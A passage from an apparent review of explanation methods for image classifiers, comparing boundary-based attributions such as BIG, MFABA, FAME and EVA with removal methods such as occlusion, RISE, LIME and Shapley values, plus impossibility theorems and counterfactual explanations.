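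Wang and colleagues conclude that, on a robust model, gradient methods that need less computation give "effectively identical explanations" to boundary methods. Their localisation scores are less favourable to this conclusion, because on the robust model integrated gradients had 65 per cent of its positive importance inside the box, against 74 per cent for BIG. On the standard model, images whose ordinary maps were closer to their boundary maps tended to have better overlap with the box, with correlations of 0.40 for the gradient and 0.35 for integrated gradients.

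### Following the attack's own path

BIG uses an attack to find an endpoint but does not use the route the attack took. In *Explaining Deep Neural Network Models with Adversarial Gradient Integration*, Pan, Li and Zhu (2021) proposed adding up the gradients along that route, which also avoids choosing a reference image. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), their method, AGI, picks a class other than the predicted one and steps towards it until the label flips or the method reaches its step limit. Because there may be hundreds of other classes, AGI repeats this for several chosen at random and averages the maps.

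A curved route can give unequal credit to two inputs with identical roles. Wang and colleagues give the example of min(x, y). If the route first raises x from 0 to 1 and then raises y, the output changes only while y rises, so y gets all the credit. A straight line raises both together and gives them equal credit.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MFABA*, object to AGI's choice of target class, because an attack aimed at one class can miss a closer boundary with another. MFABA raises the classifier's error without a target and stops when the label changes. For pixel i it adds up, over all the steps,

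½ (gᵢ at the start of the step + gᵢ at the end) × (change in pixel i),

where g is the slope of the error. Zhu and colleagues derive this from a second-order approximation, and it amounts to the trapezium rule for estimating an integral. The attack has already computed the slopes, so the map costs almost nothing extra. An attack typically takes 3 to 10 steps, against 30 to 200 evaluations for integrated gradients, and Zhu and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 100 times over leading methods.

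MFABA uses the softmax rather than the raw score of the predicted class because the raw score can rise even as the label changes to another class. Suppose the scores of classes A, B and C go from (0.4, 0.5, 0.55) to (0.5, 0.65, 0.6). The label flips from C to B although C's own score has risen. The softmax turns scores into probabilities by comparing them with one another, so C's probability falls from 35.6 to 33.8 per cent. BSM can run into the same problem when it uses the slope of f_c alone.

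AttEXplore, a later method by some of the same researchers, averages the slopes over randomly altered copies of the image at every step. It alters coarse shapes and fine textures alike. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) presents FAMPE, a method that splits the image into low frequencies, which carry overall shape, and high frequencies, which carry edges and texture. It perturbs each band independently and weights them by α and 1 − α. Each of its ten steps uses 20 altered copies.

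Yavari and colleagues compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and five networks. Their main measure was the insertion test, which restores pixels in the map's order of importance and tracks how quickly the score recovers. A deletion test does the reverse, so lower is better. These are the averages over the five networks:

| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.222 | 0.185 |
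| AGI | 0.334 | 0.156 |
| AttEXplore | 0.403 | 0.141 |
| FAMPE, one α per network | 0.425 | 0.129 |
| FAMPE, α chosen for each image | 0.460 | 0.123 |

With one α per network, FAMPE improved the insertion score on four of the five networks, by 15.4 per cent on MaxViT-T and by about 4 to 6 per cent on the other three. When Yavari and colleagues switched off the frequency split, the scores returned to AttEXplore's, so the split accounts for the gain. FAMPE took 0.30 seconds per explanation on the network they timed, about the same as AttEXplore, while AGI took 1.07 seconds.

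Choosing α for each image raises the score further, but the selection procedure runs a shortened insertion test, so it optimises the same measure used to evaluate the maps. Yavari and colleagues acknowledge this and also checked the maps against the object boxes. The most important pixel fell inside a box in 75.4 per cent of cases for AttEXplore, 76.4 per cent for FAMPE with one α per network and 77.4 per cent with α chosen for each image. Most of the improvement came from MaxViT-T, and on Inception-v3 FAMPE was about two points worse than AttEXplore.

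FAMPE depends on the boundary less than its description suggests. At each step, the method moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction of its average slope's sign and multiplies this movement by the average slope. The product is always the slope's absolute value times a constant, so a FAMPE map is a sum of absolute slopes at ten points along the attack. The boundary affects the map only by influencing where those points lie.

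### Pushing the score down for 500 steps

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, use the change itself as the map. FAME, which adapts an older attack of Günther's, works as follows:

1. Compute the slope of the predicted class's score at every pixel.
2. Divide all the slopes by the largest one, then move each pixel against its slope by up to 1/255 of the brightness range.
3. Repeat until there have been 500 steps.
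4. Take the absolute difference between the final image and the original, and convert it to greyscale.
5. Blur the result and divide it by its maximum, so that importance runs from 0 to 1.

FAME has no rule for stopping when the label changes. The pixel with the steepest slope moves by 1/255 at each step, so 500 steps are enough to take it across the whole brightness range. For a linear score, continuing past the flip makes no difference after the final scaling, because every step has the same direction. In a deep network, the slopes change between steps and the map can include changes made long after the flip, so it is not a map of the smallest change that crosses the boundary. In the two-region picture, FAME would dim only region 1, although region 2 is much closer to flipping the label.

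Zhang and Günther mainly compare FAME with the Grad-CAM family. Grad-CAM takes a late layer of the network, often a grid of only 7 × 7 cells, weights it by gradients and enlarges the result to the size of the image. This assumes that each cell depends on the pixels underneath it. They applied FAME to single cells and found that in deeper networks a cell can depend on pixels well outside its own area. In face-recognition networks, cells at the top of the grid depended on the centre of the face.

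The ImageNet test used 5,000 photographs, five for each category. To compute IoU, a threshold first turns the map into a region. IoU is the area that this region shares with the object's box, divided by the total area the two cover. The removal test ROAD-Delete measures how much the prediction worsens when the most important pixels are removed. Higher scores are better on both measures.

| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | ROAD-Delete, 10% removed | 30% | 50% |
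|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 38.8 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 0.267 | 1.035 | 2.256 |
| FullGradCAM | 48.8 | 33.1 | 13.1 | 0.253 | 1.020 | 2.289 |
| FAME | 46.1 | 29.1 | 10.8 | 0.425 | 1.150 | 2.167 |

FullGradCAM, which combines gradients from all layers, matches the bounding boxes best. FAME does far better than the other two methods when the test removes a tenth of the pixels, but worse than both when it removes half, so its ranking seems most useful for the highest-ranked pixels. Zhang and Günther note that a classifier may not need the whole object, so a lower IoU doesn't necessarily mean a worse explanation.

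Zhang and Günther also tested FAME against a removal-based method, CorrRISE, on face recognition, where the network computes a similarity score for two photographs. CorrRISE covers random parts of the faces with black patches, 500 times per pair, and checks which patches go with a lower similarity. FAME changes the pixels to reduce the similarity directly. They then deleted or inserted pixels in the order given by each method's map and measured how often the network still verified faces correctly.

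On the largest network, FAME did better than CorrRISE in six of eight test conditions for deletion and six of eight for insertion. Most of the differences were small. Lower accuracy is better under deletion, and with profile photographs it averaged 55.8 per cent for FAME and 56.3 per cent for CorrRISE. The exception was pairs of frontal photographs, where the figures were 65.7 and 86.5 per cent. CorrRISE did better under deletion on faces filmed from far away. FAME was also faster, taking 2,116 seconds to process 700 pairs, while CorrRISE took 7,426.

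The number of steps and the amount of blur both affect the map. Zhang and Günther found that maps settled between about 75 and 200 steps, and that going beyond 300 mostly added background. The maps looked noisy with little blur and highlighted almost the whole face with a lot of blur.

### Keeping the change on the object

An ordinary adversarial change, the smallest change that stops a network from recognising a bird, for example, often spreads over the whole image rather than being concentrated on the bird. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, consider two reasons. An image has so many pixels that tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the score. A deep network can also amplify a small change from layer to layer, and a search for the smallest change will exploit this.

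Their remedy is to penalise changes inside the network as well as changes to the pixels. Let M(x′) be the original class's score minus the highest other score, so that the label flips when M falls below zero. The search minimises

(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σ ‖C⁽ˡ⁾(x′) − C⁽ˡ⁾(x)‖² + λ ‖x′ − x‖²,

where C⁽ˡ⁾ is the output of layer l and the sum runs over a chosen set of layers. The middle term is the perceptual distance, and it discourages changes that grow on their way through the network. Elliott and colleagues set T to −2 for ImageNet, so the search aims for a point some way past the boundary. They then square the change in each pixel, average it over the colour channels and blur the result to make a region map.

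They also ran the search without the middle term, which isolates the effect of the perceptual distance. They drew a box around the largest important area in each of 2,000 photographs and counted an error when it overlapped the true box by less than half. The error rate was 46 per cent without the term and 43 per cent with it. Multiplying the map by the gradient lowered the rate to 41 per cent, the best result of any method they tested. Grad-CAM's rate was 48 per cent.

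With the same moderate blur, the term also improved the deletion score from 0.15 to 0.11 and the insertion score from 0.54 to 0.62. RISE, a removal-based method that hides random parts of the image, scored 0.12 and 0.65. The term also raised how often the most important point lay on the object, from 81.2 to 85.1 per cent, but two removal-based methods still did better, at 86.7 and 88.0 per cent.

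The maps sometimes highlighted things beside the object, such as the children near a tricycle, the pipes of a rain barrel and the people in front of an alp. Elliott and colleagues list these as failures, but a classifier could well use children as evidence for a tricycle. The map would then explain the classifier correctly, even though it highlighted something other than the object.

Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021) tried a related restriction in *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* They limited the search using SSIM, a measure of how similar two images look. The changes fell in the regions that class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM, marked as contributing to the classification.

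### Covering every change within a budget

An attack examines only some of the possible changes, so it can miss one that flips the label. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) uses verification methods to cover all changes up to a given size, the budget. Its method, EVA, first computes the adversarial overlap, which is the largest lead any other class can gain over the predicted one when every pixel may change within the budget. If the overlap is negative, no change within the budget can flip the label. EVA then freezes a group of pixels, lets only the rest change, and computes the overlap again. The group's importance is how much the overlap falls.

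On the three-region picture, let each region change by up to 0.583, which is just enough to reach the boundary, so the overlap is zero. Freezing a region removes its share of the 3.5-point drop in score:

- Region 1: 0.583 × 3 = 1.75
- Region 2: 0.583 × 1 = 0.58
- Region 3: 0.583 × 2 = 1.17

With the same budget, a map of the smallest change was flat, whereas EVA ranks the regions.

Computing the exact overlap is too slow for a deep network, so EVA uses upper bounds from verification. These bounds cover every change in the budget, which means EVA cannot miss a flip. But the importance values are not guaranteed, because each is the difference between two upper bounds and either may be loose. Tighter bounds produced better maps. On handwritten digits, the insertion score was 0.588 with the loosest verification method and 0.736 with the tightest. Replacing verification with random sampling gave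 0.621, and the best of the eight rival methods tested on the digits scored 0.633.

Fel and colleagues could not run full verification on ImageNet networks, so they sampled random changes, recorded the range of values in a late layer and applied verification only to the layers after it. This gives up the guarantee, since sampling can miss extreme values. The resulting insertion score of 0.289 was the highest in their comparison, but Grad-CAM++ reached 0.285 and was thousands of times faster than EVA, which needed about 65 seconds per image.

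EVA can also show where evidence is missing from an input. On digit images, Fel and colleagues chose a target label and let pixels either only increase or only decrease in value, so the map showed separately where adding a stroke and where removing one would bring a 4 closer to a 9.

A proof also connects EVA to the smallest flipping change. Suppose that change is unique and the budget is exactly its size. Freezing any pixel that the change alters then makes a flip impossible, so that pixel gets a positive importance, while every other pixel gets zero because freezing it still allows the change. The proof uses the exact overlap, which EVA can only bound. The result also depends on the budget. With a slightly larger one, a second flipping change may fit, and freezing a pixel that only one of the two changes alters would no longer prevent a flip.

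## The case for explaining by removal

In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) conclude that a linear classifier's gradient map cannot identify what mattered in a particular image, because the map is the same for every image. In the three-region example, the weights (3, 1, −2) that Wang and colleagues favour would be the same even for a completely black image, whereas the losses from removal depend on the brightness in the image. The two sides disagree about whether an explanation should describe the classifier's rule or the evidence in a particular image.

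Supporters of removal argue that a feature's contribution is whatever is lost when the feature is removed. Covert and colleagues trace this idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, a way to find a cause by comparing two cases that differ only in whether the suspected cause is present. They see less value in showing people single alternative inputs with another label, because many would be needed to illustrate every feature's influence. A removal method can test many removals and summarize the results as one number per feature.

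### Three choices

According to Covert and colleagues, three independent choices are enough to specify any of the 26 methods they studied.

- **How to remove features.** Most classifiers need a complete input, so a method has to put something in place of the missing part. The result should not depend on what was there before. Blurring fails this test, because a blurred mountain still looks like a mountain.
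- **What to measure.** Most methods track the score or probability of the predicted class. Others track the error against the true label. If a classifier mistakes a dog for a cat, a region that supports "cat" has a positive influence on the prediction but a negative one on its accuracy.
- **How to summarise the results.** With d regions there are 2ᵈ sets of regions that could stay visible. A method can remove one region at a time, average over many sets, fit a simple model to the results, or search for one small set that matters.

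Covert and colleagues could build and compare more than 60 new methods by recombining the existing ones, because any choice of one kind works with any choice of another. Below, u(S) is the measured output when only the regions in the set S are visible, and D is the set of all regions.

### Sliding a patch across the image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether a classifier located the object in a photograph or relied on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the predicted label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature in a late layer responded to the lettering, but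 the classification depended most on the wheel.

This procedure is called occlusion. The importance of region i is the output it takes away:

aᵢ = u(D) − u(D without i).

The user chooses the patch size and the stride, which is the distance the patch moves each time. On an image n pixels wide, a patch of width k with stride s has (n − k)/s + 1 positions in each direction, if it stays inside the image. A 64-pixel patch with stride 8 has 21 × 21 = 441 positions on a 224 × 224 image. With stride 1 it would have 25,921, so a finer map takes far more computation.

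When patches overlap, several can cover the same pixel. The algorithm in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) adds up the proportional drops in the score at each pixel, then scales the map to sum to one. With the patch and stride above, 64 patches cover a pixel in the middle of the image but only one covers a pixel in the corner, so a plain sum would favour the middle. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of patches that cover it corrects this.

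Patch size affects what the map can show as well as how sharp it is, and no single size suits both large and small objects. A small patch may leave enough of a dog visible for the classifier to recognise it, so the score hardly changes wherever the patch is placed. A large patch can hide the dog and the ball together, and then the drop in score does not show which of them mattered.

### Random masks

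Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, avoid a fixed patch by hiding random combinations of areas. Their method works as follows:

1. Draw a 7 × 7 grid and make each cell visible or hidden with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid smoothly to 256 × 256 and cut a 224 × 224 mask from it at a random offset.
3. Multiply the image by the mask, so that hidden areas go black, and record the probability of the class.
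4. Repeat this thousands of times, then give each pixel the average probability over the masks, weighted by how visible the pixel was in each.

For N masks Mⱼ, the importance of pixel p is

S(p) = Σⱼ f(x ⊙ Mⱼ) · Mⱼ(p) / (N · E[M]),

where ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication and E[M] is the average visibility. The coarse grid reduces the number of possible patterns, and its smooth edges make it less likely that the mask itself will trigger a strange response. Hiding pixels independently could change the classifier's output in the way an adversarial example does.

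In the three-region picture, with each region visible half the time and the raw score as the output, the averages are 1.5, 2 and 0. This ranks the regions in the same order as occlusion. Region 3 gets zero because a region with no effect receives the average score over all masks, which happens to be zero here. RISE values are therefore useful for comparing regions, but they don't measure how much each region contributed.

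Petsiuk and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with deletion and insertion tests. For the ResNet50 network, the results were:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE also came first on a second network, VGG16. These tests hide and restore pixels, as RISE does, which could favour it. But RISE also did well at placing the point it rated most important on the labelled object. On one set of photographs it did so 87.3 per cent of the time with VGG16, against 80.0 for the best method with access to the network's internals. With ResNet50 it was slightly behind such a method, at 88.9 against 90.6. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that RISE is slow and that its maps can be noisy, especially when objects vary in size.

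The maps can also explain mistakes. ResNet50 gave some probability to "cow" for a photograph of sheep, and the map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have contained few black sheep.

*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as a control, with 4,000 masks on an 8 × 8 grid. If a method designed for a particular kind of network is no more faithful than RISE, its access to the network's internals provides no benefit.

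### Sharing the score among regions

Occlusion removes each region while all the others stay in place, which can mislead when regions work together. The earlier two-region picture had brightnesses (2.5, 1.6) and the score min(x₁ − 1, 3x₂ − 3), so label A needed both regions to be bright. With black as the replacement, its scores are:

- both regions visible: 1.5
- only region 1 visible: −3
- only region 2 visible: −1
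- neither visible: −3

Occlusion gives region 1 a value of 1.5 − (−1) = 2.5 and region 2 a value of 1.5 − (−3) = 4.5. These add up to 7, but the two regions together raise the score by only 4.5. Removing either region also removes the part of the score that depends on both, so occlusion counts that part twice. When two regions contain the same evidence, occlusion undercounts it, because removing only one of them barely lowers the score.

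Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. Start from a black image and reveal the regions one at a time, crediting each with the change in score when it appears. A region's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/d) Σ_S [u(S with i) − u(S)] / C(d − 1, |S|).

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out region i, and C(d − 1, |S|) is the number of such sets of size |S|.

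In the two-region picture, region 1 adds nothing if it appears first and 2.5 if it appears second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.25. Region 2 adds 2 if it appears first and 4.5 if it appears second, so its value is 3.25. The two values now total 4.5. Covert and colleagues consider Shapley values the most complete of the summaries. Only Shapley values divide the whole difference in score among the regions, treat regions with identical effects equally, give nothing to regions with no effect, and add together when two scores are added.

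The occlusion value is one term in this average. When S contains every region except i, the bracket in the formula equals the occlusion value, which is the credit region i receives when it appears last. This term has weight 1/d. In the three-region picture, the score is a plain sum, so each region adds the same amount whether it appears first, second or last. Shapley values and occlusion therefore both give (3, 4, 0).

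LIME reaches similar quantities by fitting a model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, presented it as a way to explain any classifier's predictions. For images, it first divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It hides random combinations of them and looks for one number bᵢ per superpixel that minimises

Σ_S π(S) · (b₀ + Σ_{i in S} bᵢ − u(S))² + Ω(b).

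The weight π determines which combinations matter most to the fit, and the penalty Ω pushes most of the numbers to zero. As *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out, this simple sum can be very different from the network, and LIME has to fit a new one for every image.

Covert and colleagues proved that, without the penalty, some choices of π turn LIME into several of the other methods. If π gives weight only to the full image and the images with one region missing, the fitted numbers are the occlusion values. Equal weights give the Banzhaf value, which is a region's average effect over all combinations of the others. RISE computes only part of this effect, because it averages the output with the region visible but does not subtract the average with it hidden. A third weighting gives Shapley values, and the popular KernelSHAP method uses it to estimate them from a sample of combinations.

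### Searching for one mask

Fong and Vedaldi search for a single informative mask instead of averaging over many. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 removes it. Their "deletion game" minimises

λ · ‖1 − m‖₁ + f(image with mask m applied),

so it looks for a small area whose removal makes the class probability collapse. Their "preservation game" looks for a small area that keeps the probability high by itself.

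The search adjusts the mask by following gradients for 300 steps. If unrestricted, it can find a mask that confuses the network without removing the object. In one example, the mask drew swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it put sharp shapes in the sky instead of deleting a pole. To prevent this, Fong and Vedaldi blur the masked region, learn the mask on a coarse 28 × 28 grid, penalise irregular shapes and shift the mask slightly at random during the search. Removal needs such defences against adversarial examples when a search is free to choose the mask.

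Anyone can check the result by editing the image. In a photograph of a truck, another explanation method had highlighted the rear bumper. Covering the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, while covering a box based on the learned mask greatly reduced it.

The user still has to set λ, which balances the size of the area against the drop in probability. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) removes this choice. Its method finds the highest-scoring mask of a fixed area, then looks for the smallest area that reaches a required score.

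### What each method costs

These are the numbers of model calls for one 224 × 224 image. The settings for RISE and the sliding patch come from Petsiuk and colleagues.

| Method | Assumptions | Model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 64-pixel patch, stride 8, plus the original image | 442 |
| RISE | VGG16 or ResNet50 | 4,000 or 8,000 |
| LIME | Petsiuk and colleagues' setting, or the figure Fong and Vedaldi give | 1,000 or 5,000 |
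| Shapley values, exact | 7 × 7 grid, so 49 regions | about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Shapley values, exact | every pixel a separate region | about 10¹⁵¹⁰⁴ |
| Shapley values, sampled | 49 regions, 100 random orders | 4,802 |
| Optimised mask | 300 steps, without the search for a starting mask | 300, each with a gradient |

At a thousand images a second, the exact calculation for 49 regions would take about 18,000 years, so people sample orders instead. Each sampled order needs 48 new images, because all orders share the fully hidden and fully visible ones.

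### What removal offers

Occlusion, RISE, LIME and sampled Shapley values need only a classifier's outputs, so they work on a decision forest or on a commercial model that users can only query. Some boundary searches also work without gradients, but they are designed to find a change of label, while removal applies to any measurable output. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues used RISE on an image-captioning system and made separate maps for the words "horse" and "carriage".

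Removal also measures the effect of a large change. In the three-region picture, the shortest path to the boundary hardly altered region 2, although that region contributed the most to the score. A region can also contribute a lot to the score even if removing it does not flip the label, as was the case for region 1. A boundary perturbation consists of changes in brightness, and converting them into credit for the score requires a further step, such as the integral in BIG.

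### The impossibility theorems

People often use these amounts to predict how a classifier would respond if a feature changed a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can be no better than guessing. Their result covers methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** the values add up to the difference between the output for the image and the average output for the baseline.
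- **Linear:** if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the value it would get from its own function alone.

Shapley values, in the form called SHAP, have both properties, and so do integrated gradients.

An image with one pixel illustrates the idea. The pixel has brightness t = 2, and the baseline is black (t = 0). Classifier A's score is t/2, while classifier B's score is t up to t = 1.5 and 3 − t after that. Both scores are 0 at the baseline and 1 at t = 2, so by completeness the pixel's attributed value is 1 for both classifiers. Yet making the pixel slightly brighter raises A's score and lowers B's. By linearity, the example extends to images with many pixels, since the other pixels can have their own separate functions.

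In the general theorem, a user tries to decide between two behaviours near the image, such as a rising score and a falling one, from the feature's value alone. Sensitivity is the chance of recognising the second behaviour when it is there, and specificity is the chance of not reporting it when it isn't. Both refer to the worst case over all possible classifiers. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

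A coin toss achieves 0.5 for each, which already meets this limit.

The proof assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the range of small changes being considered, as a black image usually does. It also requires a class of classifiers flexible enough to behave one way near the image and differently elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLU units meet this condition. Linear classifiers do not, and the methods correctly recover how linear classifiers behave. For small enough changes, the plain gradient always distinguishes a sensitive feature from an insensitive one.

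Occlusion, RISE and LIME are not complete in general, so the theorem does not cover them directly. But occlusion gives the pixel a value of 1 in both A and B, so it cannot distinguish them either. The theorem as stated does not cover BIG, because BIG's baseline depends on the classifier.

One reply is that removal was meant for a different question. In both A and B, blacking out the pixel lowers the score by one point, so the value of 1 is correct. This defense works well for occlusion, which measures one specific removal, but less well for Shapley values, because an average can hide effects. Suppose a score is 2 when exactly one of two regions is visible and 0 otherwise. With both visible, removing either one raises the score by 2, yet both Shapley values are zero. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials by Liu and colleagues that took Shapley values near zero to mean that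 an eligibility criterion had no effect. The two-region example shows that this inference is unsafe even when the effect in question is that of removal.

A worst-case theorem also leaves open whether trained networks are easier to explain than the constructed ones. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed single features by up to 10 per cent of their range. In almost all tests, SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance, both at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output and at finding features the output was sensitive to. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image tests treated single pixels as features, so they are weaker evidence about regions.

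Their remedy is to test the change of interest directly, many times. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the feature does, and the user wants to detect a 1 per cent change in output when the feature moves by up to 5 per cent. Their formula gives 92 per cent sensitivity after five random tests of one feature, with no false alarms. For ten features that can vary together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, exceeding 90 per cent sensitivity takes about 20,000 tests. These results support altering an input and observing the output, but they don't support using one summary to answer every question.

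Others have responded by changing the properties an attribution should satisfy. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as too restrictive, keeps linearity, and builds explanations from very simple functions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes giving credit to groups of features. It dismisses the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as an unsurprising result about highly complex models, which is hard to reconcile with how simple their counterexamples are. Its own theorems show that individual attributions can fail even for simple functions with one group of correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a related limit, that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated.

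### Removing whole objects

Recent work applies removal to vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in free text. These answers have no class score to track, and commercial services often return only the text. *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On* (Goldshmidt, 2025) therefore removes objects from the image and measures how the answer changes. PixelSHAP outlines the objects with existing segmentation models, masks different combinations of them, and asks the same question each time. It converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, measures its similarity to the original answer, and estimates each object's Shapley value from these similarities.

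When an image has few objects, the method needs only slightly more model calls than there are objects. Most calls mask one object at a time, so the method is close to occlusion with object-shaped patches. Goldshmidt reports a correlation of over 90 per cent between these single-removal results and full Shapley values. An explanation took 15 to 74 seconds, depending on the model.

For the main test, GPT-4o wrote questions about photographs and named the object a person would need to look at to answer each one. Goldshmidt compared three ways to hide an object: covering only the area within its outline, covering its whole bounding box, and covering the box but leaving neighbouring objects visible. The table gives the percentage of cases in which PixelSHAP ranked the named object first.

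| Model | Outline | Box | Box without neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.6 | 53.2 | 60.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59.6 | 58.1 | 67.5 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 49.3 | 43.9 | 49.8 |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 49.8 | 50.8 | 52.7 |

Masking an object along its outline can leave a silhouette from which the model still recognises it. Masking the full box also hides parts of other objects, so it changes the answers most but makes it harder to identify which object caused the change. Always choosing the most central object would have scored 37.5 per cent. Goldshmidt reports an improvement over this baseline of 23 to 30 percentage points across models, but that range is correct only for the two commercial models. The improvement was 12 points for LLaVA and 15 for Llama.

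Similarity to the original answer is also less informative than a class score. It is highest when the answer is unchanged, so masking an object can only lower it, whether that object supported the answer or made the model less sure of it. The test scores PixelSHAP on finding the object that the model should use, so if LLaVA answered from the wrong object and PixelSHAP correctly identified that object, the test would count it as an error.

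## The case for explaining by plausible alternatives

Region maps show what supports a prediction, but Goyal and colleagues argue that people who ask for an explanation usually want to know why the classifier assigned one label instead of a particular alternative. A region map for one of their photographs, of a crested auklet, might highlight the bird's crown, slender neck and coloured beak. A red-faced cormorant shares many of these features, so the map does not explain why the network predicted auklet rather than cormorant. If replacing the auklet's beak with a cormorant's would have changed the label, the beak explains the prediction.

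Supporters of this approach also want the alternative to be something that could exist. Wachter and colleagues want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, and an impossible alternative is of little use for any of these.

### Wachter's objective

Wachter and colleagues search for an alternative x′ to the input x by solving

min over x′, max over λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

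where y′ is the score the alternative should reach and d measures its distance from the original. The weight λ sets the cost of missing the target. In practice, they solve for x′, raise λ and solve again until the score is close enough to y′. They also restart from different random points, because the search can get stuck, and the different answers can serve as a set of alternatives.

The three-region picture has a score of 3.5, and the target is the boundary, where the score is 0. If d is the squared straight-line distance, the best x′ for a given λ still has a score of 3.5 / (1 + 14λ), which is 1.46 for λ = 0.1, 0.23 for λ = 1 and 0.02 for λ = 10. As λ grows, x′ approaches (0.25, 3.75, 0.5), the point DeepFool finds.

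In Wachter's objective, raising λ brings the alternative's score closer to the target but does not make the alternative more plausible. Only the distance d can favour realistic inputs. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that an adversarial image can also flip the label and stay close to the original.

Wachter and colleagues use a small network to show how much the results depend on the distance d. The network predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. They searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search gave race, which the data records as 0 or 1, values such as 0.3 and −1. When they restricted race to 0 or 1, the search raised one student's grade-point average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that usually ends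 at 4. Dividing each squared change by the feature's standard deviation gave a more believable answer, with a grade-point average of 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1 instead of 18.3.

The distance they recommend adds up the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is its typical distance from the median. In the three-region picture, the background (region 2) never varies, so any change to it makes the distance infinite. Region 3 varies twice as much as region 1, so each unit of change to it adds half as much distance. The smallest change that flips the prediction then brightens region 3 alone by 1.75, giving (1, 4, 1.75). But no natural picture has both lights this bright, because one dims as the other brightens. A distance that treats each feature separately cannot account for this link, and photographs contain many such links.

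### Borrowing regions from another photograph

Goyal and colleagues take the new content from a real photograph of the target class, which they call the distractor. They split the network in two. The first part turns a photograph into a grid of cells, each with a list of features, and the second part computes the class from the grid. For their bird classifier the grid is 7 × 7. The search works as follows:

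1. Replace one cell of the original with one cell of the distractor, and compute the probability of the target class.
2. Do this for all 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs of cells, and keep the swap that raises the probability most.
3. Repeat with the remaining cells until the target class has the highest score.

With 200 bird species, this took an average of 7.4 swaps for a random target species and 5.3 for a similar one. Each explanation took less than two seconds. The best cell to replace stayed the same 78 per cent of the time when only the distractor photograph changed, and 42 per cent when the target species changed. The lower figure is reasonable for a contrastive explanation, since a bird may differ from one species in its beak and from another in its wings.

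The swapped regions come from real images, but combining them may produce something unrealistic. In one example, the search replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. Only 20 per cent of the swaps matched the same body part in both birds. Goyal and colleagues also paste the swapped regions together to show the result, but this composite is only an illustration, because the network evaluated the mixed features and not the composite.

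In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022) choose from several distractors and require both regions to show the same part. They report explanations that are 27 per cent more consistent in this sense and an order of magnitude faster to compute.

Zhang, Yin and Lee (2025), in *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, found that matching regions could still lie outside the object, so they first choose which cells to consider. They multiply a region map by an outline of the object, which sets every background cell to zero, and rank the rest. They keep the highest-ranked cells up to a set share of the total weight and compare them only with distractor cells that lie on the object. Among these pairs, they try only the most similar. These are their results for a ResNet-50 network, counting all swaps up to the flip:

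| Method | Birds: both cells on a marked body part | Birds: same part | Birds: swaps | Dogs: both cells on a marked body part | Dogs: same part | Dogs: swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 50.9% | 6.8% | 3.5 | 34.9% | 3.6% | 4.3 |
| Vandenhende and colleagues | 60.3% | 30.2% | 3.2 | 37.2% | 16.7% | 4.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 61.9% | 29.1% | 3.0 | 38.1% | 18.2% | 4.2 |

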